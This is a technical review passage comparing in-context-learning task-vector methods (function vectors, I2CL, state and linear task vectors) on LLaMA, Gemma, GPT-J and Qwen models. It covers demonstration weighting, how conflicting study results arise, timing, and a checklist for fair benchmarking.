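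Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, extracted function vectors from LLaMA-2-7B using prompts with 4 to 10 demonstrations from five datasets, including news topics, emotions and multiple-choice mathematics. They reselected the heads for each number of demonstrations, and some of the same heads kept ranking at the top. The cosine similarity between vectors from consecutive numbers of demonstrations, such as five and six, approached 1 as the number rose.

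Chung and colleagues interpret this as the vector converging to a stable direction. That is plausible, but small changes can add up. If every neighboring pair had a cosine of 0.98 and the vector kept turning the same way, the vectors for 4 and 10 demonstrations would have a cosine of only 0.36. Comparing every vector with the one from ten demonstrations would show whether this happened. The vectors also all come from prompts with the same format, which brings their cosines closer to 1.

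Accuracy is a better measure than direction. In their emotion study, Xue and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts with a random number of demonstrations between five and nine, and the average score over all 25 language pairs was 54.9, compared with 54.5 for exactly five. Using up to four more demonstrations therefore made little difference. The researchers did not test fewer than five or report each number separately, so their results don't show where the improvement stops.

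A task vector can still depend on the number of demonstrations even after it starts to work well. For example, the state vectors of Li and colleagues cluster by the position of the demonstration they come from.

Five to ten demonstrations therefore seem a reasonable starting point for word pairs and simple classification. Tasks that are hard to infer from one example, such as sorting items by an unstated criterion, may need more.

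### How the demonstrations add up

As mentioned in the first section, the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its single demonstrations. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each demonstration contributes by fitting the weights in

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector extracted when the last token can attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query. The weight $w_i$ depends only on the demonstration's position. The same weights must fit a whole batch of prompts, which is a stricter test than fitting each prompt separately.

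An attention head's output is always a weighted sum over tokens, but this does not guarantee the result, because the weights depend on the whole prompt. Removing nine demonstrations could completely change where the head attends, in which case the separate vectors would not add up to the original.

In the main experiments with Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructed vectors kept most of the original vectors' accuracy after injection. In a small test of two tasks with 20 demonstrations, they reached 82% to 112% of the original vectors' accuracy.

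However, much of the close fit comes from what all prompts have in common. When Wang and colleagues swapped in the separate vectors from other prompts, the mean cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, compared with at least 0.925 for the correct vectors. The difference reflects the contribution of the specific demonstrations.

#### Clear and ambiguous demonstrations

Some demonstrations fit more than one rule. In a past-tense task, "let → let" is ambiguous because it could also mean "copy the word", whereas "make → made" is clear. Wang and colleagues built five tasks that mix clear and ambiguous demonstrations. The table shows the weight of each position in five-shot prompts for Gemma 2 2B. In the mixed tasks, only demonstrations 2 and 4 are clear.

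| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Present to past | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| English to French | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Present to past, mixed | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| English to French, mixed | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Capitalization, mixed | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.48 | −0.09 |

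All five demonstrations contribute in the ordinary tasks, but in the mixed tasks the two clear demonstrations supply most of the vector, and the ambiguous ones in positions 3 and 5 add little or nothing. Position explains part of this pattern, since the second demonstration also has the largest weight in the ordinary tasks. But position can't explain why, for the past tense, the fourth demonstration's weight rises from 0.28 to 0.50 while the third's falls from 0.24 to 0.07.

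The first demonstration keeps a weight of about 0.2 in these mixed tasks even though it is ambiguous. This may be because it can't attend to any other demonstration, so nothing marks it as less informative. The pattern is less clear in two other mixed tasks, which use Chinese and Japanese words. Still, starting a prompt with a clear example has no downside.

#### How the model shifts the weight

In an attention head, the last token has a query vector (unrelated to the "query" the model has to answer), and each earlier token has a key vector and a value vector. A token gets more attention the better its key matches the query vector, and its value determines what the head copies from it.

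Wang and colleagues compared the normal model with one where they had blocked attention between demonstrations. In ten-shot past-tense prompts with three clear demonstrations, the function-vector heads in the blocked model gave those three 32% of their attention, hardly more than the 30% an even split would give. In the normal model the share was 61%, so on this task the preference for clear demonstrations depends mostly on attention between demonstrations. On some other tasks, the heads showed a marked preference for clear demonstrations even in the blocked model.

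Allowing this exchange could improve the vector in two ways: by directing attention to better examples, or by changing what the heads copy from them. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took queries and keys from one version of the model and values from the other. Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy of the resulting vector, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal model and 0 if they come from the blocked one, and $b$ is the same for the values. The contribution of attention is then

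$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The contribution of the values is calculated the same way, with the two roles exchanged. Suppose accuracy is 40% in the blocked model, 60% when only the queries and keys are normal, 45% when only the values are normal, and 70% in the normal model. Attention then contributes 22.5 percentage points and the values contribute 7.5, for a total gain of 30.

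Across six models and all the mixed tasks, attention contributed at least 5 points in 146 of 180 setups, and the values contributed that much in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither contributed 5 points in 48 of 90 setups. Letting information pass between demonstrations therefore matters most when some of them are ambiguous, and it helps mainly by changing which demonstrations the model attends to.

Order has a weaker effect in the normal model than in the blocked one, where later demonstrations tend to receive more attention. For country capitals with ten demonstrations, the average position of the attention was 5.98 in the blocked model and 5.44 in the normal one, where an even spread would give 5.5. This correction was weak or absent with three demonstrations, so short prompts are probably more sensitive to order.

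### Choosing and averaging demonstrations

The most useful demonstrations exclude other plausible rules. "France → Paris" fits both "give the capital" and "give the largest city", whereas "Australia → Canberra" fits only the first. Replacing an ambiguous pair with a clear one will probably improve the vector more than adding another ambiguous pair.

This matters more for estimators that process each demonstration separately and then take a plain average. Each demonstration's vector is computed without information from the others, and all the vectors get equal weight. Suppose a clear past-tense pair gives the vector (1, 0), where the first coordinate represents the past tense and the second copying, and an ambiguous pair gives (0.5, 0.5). With three clear and seven ambiguous pairs, the plain average is (0.65, 0.35). If the clear pairs instead get 61% of the weight, which was their share of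 the attention in the ten-shot test, the result is about (0.81, 0.19).

I2CL and the mean difference between paired demonstrations both average in this way, although I2CL's fitted scales may make up for some of the loss. An average over many-shot prompts is less affected, because the model has already reweighted the demonstrations within each prompt, but a prompt containing only ambiguous pairs still counts as much as any other. These are inferences from the measured weights, and comparing a plain average with a weighted one on the same demonstrations would test them directly.

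Comparing vectors may not be a good way to find ambiguous pairs, because function vectors from all-clear and all-ambiguous prompts usually had a cosine similarity well above 0.6, often above 0.8. When the set is small, listing the rules that each pair could illustrate is more reliable. With a larger set, one can extract a vector from each pair alone, inject it into held-out queries, and drop the pairs whose vectors make the model follow the wrong rule.

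### A check of stability

The following test shows how much a vector depends on format, order and choice of demonstrations.

1. Divide the labelled pairs into three sets, and keep about 50 other pairs as test queries. Choose the layer and strength beforehand, on separate examples.
2. For each set, write prompts in three different orders and in two formats, one of them the format in which you will use the vector. This gives 18 vectors.
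3. Inject each vector into the test queries in both formats, and record accuracy with and without it. This takes about 1,800 short forward passes.
4. Compare the scores one factor at a time. With only 50 queries, ignore small differences.
5. In each format, extract another vector from shuffled-label prompts and subtract it before computing any cosine similarities. This removes most of the layout, though it also removes some of the task if the model can guess it from wrong labels.
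6. Read the wrong answers. Brackets, option letters or words in the wrong language suggest that the vector contains the format of its source prompts.

If accuracy varies mainly with the order of the demonstrations, researchers can average over more orders or use longer prompts. If it varies between sets of demonstrations, they can look for ambiguous or mislabelled pairs before adding more data. A vector unlike the task's average may also indicate a problem prompt, since Chung and colleagues found that, on news topics and emotions, prompts the model answered wrongly tended to have vectors less similar to that average. If the vector fails only in the second format, researchers can extract a separate one for that format.

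## Comparing the estimators on the same tasks

Four studies each compared several estimators on the same tasks and models, but their rankings conflict. Function vectors rank first by a wide margin in one study and last in another. In Llama 2 13B, I2CL moves from fourth of five to first when its scales are fitted to labels. Most of the conflict comes from differences between the studies in tasks, scoring and tuning, so a ranking means little without those details.

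### Word mappings and changes of style

Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four tasks required a one-word answer (antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalization), and two required a change of style (detoxification and sentiment transfer).

Function vectors outperformed in-context vectors on all four word tasks, whether the prompt was zero-shot, contained three shuffled demonstrations or was ordinary text. Both methods were less accurate in ordinary text. Function vectors still did considerably better there than the unmodified model on every task, while in-context vectors had little or no effect on some. In-context vectors outperformed function vectors on the two style tasks.

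Exact figures for three of the tasks show how large the differences can be:

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Detoxification | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment transfer | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

The detoxification row uses the base Llama 2 7B. Both style rows use the random-string pairs that made the text repetitive, so they exaggerate the usefulness of in-context vectors. In-context vectors made from plain pairs steered less strongly but still beat function vectors. The function vector's detoxification score has a standard deviation of 33 points, so some of these vectors did far more damage than others.

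Brumley and colleagues attribute the split to the causal effects of attention heads. For each task, they added up the mean indirect effects of the 20 most influential heads. Function vectors did well on tasks where this total was high, such as capitals, and badly on tasks where it was low, such as detoxification. The researchers suggest that attention heads alone don't carry out the style tasks.

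The test's design could also explain the low totals. It compares correct demonstrations with shuffled ones, and shuffling destroys an antonym task because "hot → short" no longer shows opposites. In sentiment transfer, every output is a positive review, so the shuffled prompt still shows that the answer should be positive, and restoring a head's normal output can add little. The test also tracks the probability of only one expected answer, although a polite rewrite can begin in many ways. A test that used neutral outputs in the corrupted prompts and scored the results with a sentiment classifier might find influential heads that this one missed.

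The total effect is still a useful warning sign, because it is available before any injection. But the correlation rests on only six tasks.

### Text classification

Li and colleagues compared their method, I2CL, with task vectors and in-context vectors on nine classification tasks. They used 500 test examples per task and five demonstrations per class, except on a 14-class task, where they used one per class. GPT2-XL's context window was too short for two of the tasks.

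| Method | Llama 2 7B, 9 tasks | GPT-J, 9 tasks | GPT2-XL, 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 58.13% | 61.40% | 55.08% |
| I2CL with random noise as the vector | 34.61% | – | – |
| In-context vector | 64.44% | – | – |
| Task vector | 66.16% | 64.32% | 57.33% |
| I2CL | 75.12% | 68.07% | 61.55% |
| Few-shot prompting | 76.37% | 68.14% | 57.19% |

I2CL scores highest in all three models, but it beats the task vector by 9 points in Llama 2 7B and by only about 4 in the other two. In GPT-J, the task vector does better on three of the nine tasks.

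I2CL used gradient descent to fit its scales to the labels of the demonstrations. The task vector and the in-context vector had no such training, so part of I2CL's lead comes from supervised training. The task vector did need 32 extra labelled examples per task to choose a layer, and the in-context vector's strength was chosen by hand for each task.

I2CL's training can raise accuracy above what demonstrations alone achieve. In a synthetic task, Li and colleagues labelled random strings "A", random special characters "B" and random numbers "C". Accuracy was 32.6% zero-shot, 66.2% with demonstrations and 86.5% with I2CL. An exact copy of the demonstrations' effect would have scored about 66%, because the demonstrations did not convey this arbitrary labelling well.

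The noise control is weaker than it looks, because the model with noise scored 34.61% and random guessing would average about 33% on these nine tasks. Setting the noise's scales to zero would have restored the zero-shot accuracy of 58%, but the fitting procedure evidently didn't find that solution. The control shows that arbitrary directions don't help, but any vector that preserves the model's zero-shot accuracy would beat it.

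Li and colleagues tried a harder control, a vector from another task, transferring both the averages and the scales between many pairs of tasks. Transfers between the two film-review datasets, SST-2 and MR, improved accuracy in both directions, and transfers from the five-way sentiment task SST-5 improved accuracy on both datasets. Some transfers worked in only one direction, as between hate-speech detection and SST-2. Similar tasks can therefore share part of what a vector contributes.

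#### How tuning changes the ranking

Kwon and colleagues ran five estimators on eight of the same nine benchmarks, with 30 demonstrations and five models. In their main comparison they left I2CL's scales at the default values, because they wanted to compare methods without gradient descent. They also ran I2CL with its scales fitted as its inventors intended. These are the average accuracies in percent:

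| Model | No injection | Function vector | Task vector | State vector | I2CL, default | I2CL, fitted | Linear task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.15 | 58.94 | 68.86 | 69.76 | 62.88 | 68.76 | 77.62 | 84.74 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.70 | 71.28 | 75.51 | 76.01 | 70.78 | 74.02 | 79.57 | 85.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.43 | 61.48 | 65.84 | 68.25 | 62.61 | 77.25 | 71.19 | 75.94 |
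| Llama 2 13B | 59.15 | 60.02 | 69.40 | 70.22 | 60.37 | 80.46 | 79.46 | 82.97 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.48 | 66.75 | 70.75 | 70.37 | 66.42 | 71.83 | 75.46 | 82.66 |

The published average for fitted I2CL in Qwen-3-8B is 72.10%, but the eight task scores average 74.02%, which is the figure in the table. Llama 2 13B has a smaller mismatch, where the task scores average 80.32% instead of the published 80.46%. Neither mismatch changes the order of the estimators.

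With default scales, I2CL scores far below the linear task vector in every model. Fitting the scales adds 3 to 20 points, which puts I2CL first in both Llama 2 models. In Llama 2 7B, it also beats few-shot prompting.

The abstract reports that the linear task vector improves average accuracy by 9.2%. That figure is its lead over the state vector in Llama 2 13B, the largest lead in any of the five models. Its lead over the best method with default settings ranges from 2.9 to 9.2 points and averages 5.7. If fitted I2CL is included in the comparison, the average lead falls to 1.6 points, and the linear task vector trails by 6.1 points in Llama 2 7B and 1.0 in Llama 2 13B.

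In Llama 2 7B, two tasks account for nearly all of the linear task vector's shortfall against fitted I2CL. One is Subj, where the few-shot predictions that the linear task vector copies were poor. The other is hate speech, where the linear task vector scored 55.7%, few-shot prompting 64.6% and fitted I2CL 72.0%. On the other six tasks, fitted I2CL averaged 77.4% and the linear task vector 77.2%. Fitting to labels helped on Subj and hate speech in this model, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B, fitted I2CL scored 50.1% on hate speech, below the unmodified model's 60.6%.

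The two teams' results agree well on the eight benchmarks they share in Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues' scores average 60.2% with no injection, 76.5% with demonstrations and 76.6% with fitted I2CL, all within about a point of Kwon and colleagues' averages. The task vector averages differ by 3 points. The apparent conflict over whether I2CL beats a task vector therefore comes almost entirely from whether I2CL's scales are fitted or left at their defaults. Fitted I2CL beats the task vector in both studies, while default I2CL loses to it.

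#### More labels and more demonstrations

Kwon and colleagues also gave every method the same pool of 256 training queries in LLaMA-3.1-8B. All the methods except the linear task vector used the queries' labels. The extra data raised the task vector from 70.75% to 72.32% and the state vector from 70.37% to 72.55%, which reduced the linear task vector's lead from 4.7 to 2.9 points. I2CL kept its default scales in this test, so it didn't benefit fully from the labels.

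Of the estimators, only the linear task vector improved with more demonstrations. Its accuracy rose from 74.9% with 10 demonstrations to 77.1% with 50, while few-shot prompting improved by about 3 points. The function vector and I2CL barely changed, and the task vector and state vector each lost slightly less than a point. A comparison with many demonstrations therefore somewhat favors the linear task vector.

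### Why function vectors win in some studies and lose in others

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors beat an averaged task vector by 48 points in GPT-J. In their study of state vectors, Li and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 2 7B, where the function vector averaged 22.8% on six tasks and a single-prompt task vector averaged 53.7%. Only two of those tasks, antonyms and English-to-French translation, are among the six in Todd and colleagues' main results.

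Li and colleagues ran all 12 of their tasks on both models, so it is possible to regroup their scores:

| Model and tasks | Function vector | Task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, the six word tasks of Todd and colleagues | 53.0% | 39.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-J, six other tasks | 21.9% | 43.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, the six word tasks of Todd and colleagues | 67.9% | 82.6% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, six other tasks | 21.5% | 56.3% | 77.7% |

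Function vectors still perform better with the original model and tasks, but they perform worse when either the model or the tasks change. This rules out the simplest explanation, that one team's implementation was broken, and leaves several narrower explanations.

#### Adding or replacing

On the same six tasks in GPT-J, the function vector scored 57.5% in Todd and colleagues' study and 53.0% in Li and colleagues' study, while the hidden-state method's score rose from 9.5% to 39.5%. The gap probably shrank because the two studies applied the hidden state differently. Todd and colleagues added the averaged hidden state at layer 9, whereas Li and colleagues replaced the hidden state at a layer chosen for each task.

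It isn't clear how much of this came from replacement and how much from a better layer. Jorgensen and colleagues showed that addition can also work reasonably well at a later layer, especially after centring. This difference can't explain the reversal between GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, because Li and colleagues used replacement in both.

#### The kind of task

The six other tasks in the table are mostly factual, such as naming a musician's instrument or a landmark's country. Function vectors did much worse on most of them, sometimes scoring close to zero. On naming an athlete's sport, they scored 0.8% in GPT-J and 1.4% in Llama 2 7B, compared with 46.4% and 86.9% for task vectors. Todd and colleagues had also found that function vectors had little effect on this task at any layer. There is therefore good evidence that the performance of function vectors depends on the task, but the cause is unknown.

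The estimators' ranking changes again when the output is a number. When Kwon and colleagues tested linear functions, the function vector had the second-lowest mean squared error of the five estimators, at 5.23, and the task vector had the highest, at 5.97. On classification in the same model, the task vector was 4 points more accurate than the function vector. No estimator did much better on the linear functions than always answering zero, so this reversal matters less than the one on factual tasks.

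#### Which answers count

Classification studies usually let the model choose only among the permitted labels, which removes one of the things a vector can contribute. AGNews, the news-topic task, shows this clearly in Llama 2 7B:

| Answers the model may give | No vector | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token (Li and colleagues) | 0.0% | 57.7% | 47.8% |
| Only the four labels (Kwon and colleagues) | 72.4% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

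The function vector adds 58 points under one rule and subtracts 1 under the other. It apparently gets the model to answer with a topic but doesn't help it choose the right one. The task vector gains less from the open format but helps slightly with the choice. This explanation is an inference, since the two studies also differ in templates and one of the label words, but a difference this large is hard to explain otherwise.

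This probably explains much of why function vectors look so weak in the study by Kwon and colleagues, where they add only about 1 to 3 points to zero-shot accuracy. It also means that tasks are better divided by whether the vector has to supply the format, the mapping or both than into "word tasks" and "classification".

#### Counting only the queries that few-shot prompting solves

Todd and colleagues excluded test queries that the model got wrong with ten demonstrations. Li and colleagues didn't, as shown by their few-shot prompting scores, which are well below 100%.

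This difference changes the scores but probably not the order, because the same filter applies to every method in a comparison. If all the correct answers in GPT-J came from queries that few-shot prompting also solves, filtering would raise the function vector's accuracy on the six word tasks from 53% to about 61%, and the task vector's from 40% to about 46%. The function vector would still score higher by a similar margin.

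#### The number of heads

Todd and colleagues kept roughly 2 to 3% of each model's heads, which meant 10 for GPT-J and 50 for Llama 2 13B. Kwon and colleagues used 10 in every model, which is 0.6% of the heads in Llama 2 13B. Li and colleagues also describe using the top 10.

The difference is documented, but we can only guess at its effect. Using too few heads could explain why function vectors beat task vectors on word tasks in GPT-J, where 10 heads is the recommended number, but lose to them in Llama 2 7B. It wouldn't explain the failures on factual tasks, which are just as bad in GPT-J. Using more heads may not put function vectors ahead either, since the 100-head function vectors in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* only matched a patched task vector. Running Llama 2 7B on the 12 tasks with 10, 20 and 40 heads would help settle the question.

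The length of the vector is also uncertain. Li and colleagues describe the function vector as the average of the ten heads' outputs instead of their sum, which would probably make it too weak to have much effect. But this function vector scored 98.6% on capitalization in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that the description is imprecise.

### Preparation time and time per query

Kwon and colleagues timed each method on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The last column shows the preparation time divided by the time saved per query compared with few-shot prompting.

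| Method | Preparation | Time per query | Queries needed to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2CL, default scales | 1.3 s | 0.025 s | 7 |
| State vector | 27.8 s | 0.029 s | about 140 |
| Task vector | 27.8 s | 0.024 s | about 140 |
| Linear task vector | 42.7 s | 0.023 s | about 210 |
| Function vector | 199.0 s | 0.061 s | about 1,200 |
| Few-shot prompting | – | 0.224 s | – |

The time for I2CL doesn't include fitting the scales, which took one to two minutes on an A100 in the original I2CL paper. At that speed, fitted I2CL would save time only after roughly 300 to 600 queries. The table therefore doesn't show that I2CL is both the fastest method to prepare and one of the most accurate.

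Most of the time spent preparing the function vector presumably goes into testing attention heads, which the original method does only once for all tasks. Its queries are probably slow because of the implementation, since adding one vector at one layer takes almost no computation.

A few-shot query took ten times as long as a zero-shot one, which suggests that the model processed the demonstrations again for every query. Caching them would make few-shot prompting faster, so it would take more queries for a task vector to make up for its preparation time.

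Kwon and colleagues also trained LoRA to match the few-shot hidden states, the same target as the linear task vector. With 10 demonstrations, the linear task vector was faster to prepare and more accurate. With 30 or 50, LoRA was more accurate but took about three times as long, roughly two minutes, which is hardly a serious obstacle for anyone with that many demonstrations.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

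1. **Report the floor and the few-shot score for every task.** State whether the model may answer with any token or only with the permitted labels. If possible, use both rules, since the difference shows whether a vector supplies the format or helps with the choice.

2. **Give every method the same labelled examples.** Count the ones used to choose layers, heads and strengths as well as the demonstrations. If a method needs 32 extra labels, add those examples to the few-shot prompt too, or train LoRA on them.

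3. **Tune every method equally.** This means trying a similar number of settings for each method, on the same held-out examples. A method that fits its scales by gradient descent should do so in at least one version of the comparison. Researchers who want to exclude training can report the untrained version separately, as Kwon and colleagues did.

4. **Use the published settings for each baseline.** For function vectors, this includes the number of heads and whether to add or average their outputs. For task vectors, it includes whether the vector replaces the hidden state or is added to it.

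5. **Include three control vectors.** Use random noise of the same length as the real vector, a vector from shuffled-label prompts, and a vector from another task with a similar format. Inject each at the same place and strength, and refit any scales.

6. **Repeat the extraction with several sets of demonstrations.** Five is a reasonable minimum, and every method should get the same five. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the linear task vector's score on Subj had a standard deviation of 11.4 points across sets, far more than most of the gaps between methods.

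7. **Use enough test queries.** With 500 queries, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. With 50, it is more than 6.

8. **Measure fluency on longer outputs.** Count repetitive or unreadable text as a failure instead of leaving it out.

9. **Measure agreement with few-shot predictions as well as accuracy.** A method fitted to labels can be more accurate than few-shot prompting while agreeing with it less. A method that copies few-shot prompting can agree closely and still do badly, as on Subj in Llama 2 7B.

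10. **Show the results for each task and model.** An average can hide a complete failure on one task, and the largest lead in any model is not the typical lead.

The control vectors are most informative together. Suppose a model scores 50% with no vector, 75% with the real task vector, 49% with noise, 54% with a vector from another task and 70% with a vector from shuffled-label prompts. Then about 20 of the 25 points gained come from things that shuffled prompts still show, such as the format and the possible answers, and only about 5 depend on the correct pairing of inputs and outputs. If the model can guess the task from wrong labels, the shuffled-label vector will contain some of the mapping, and 5 points will be an underestimate.
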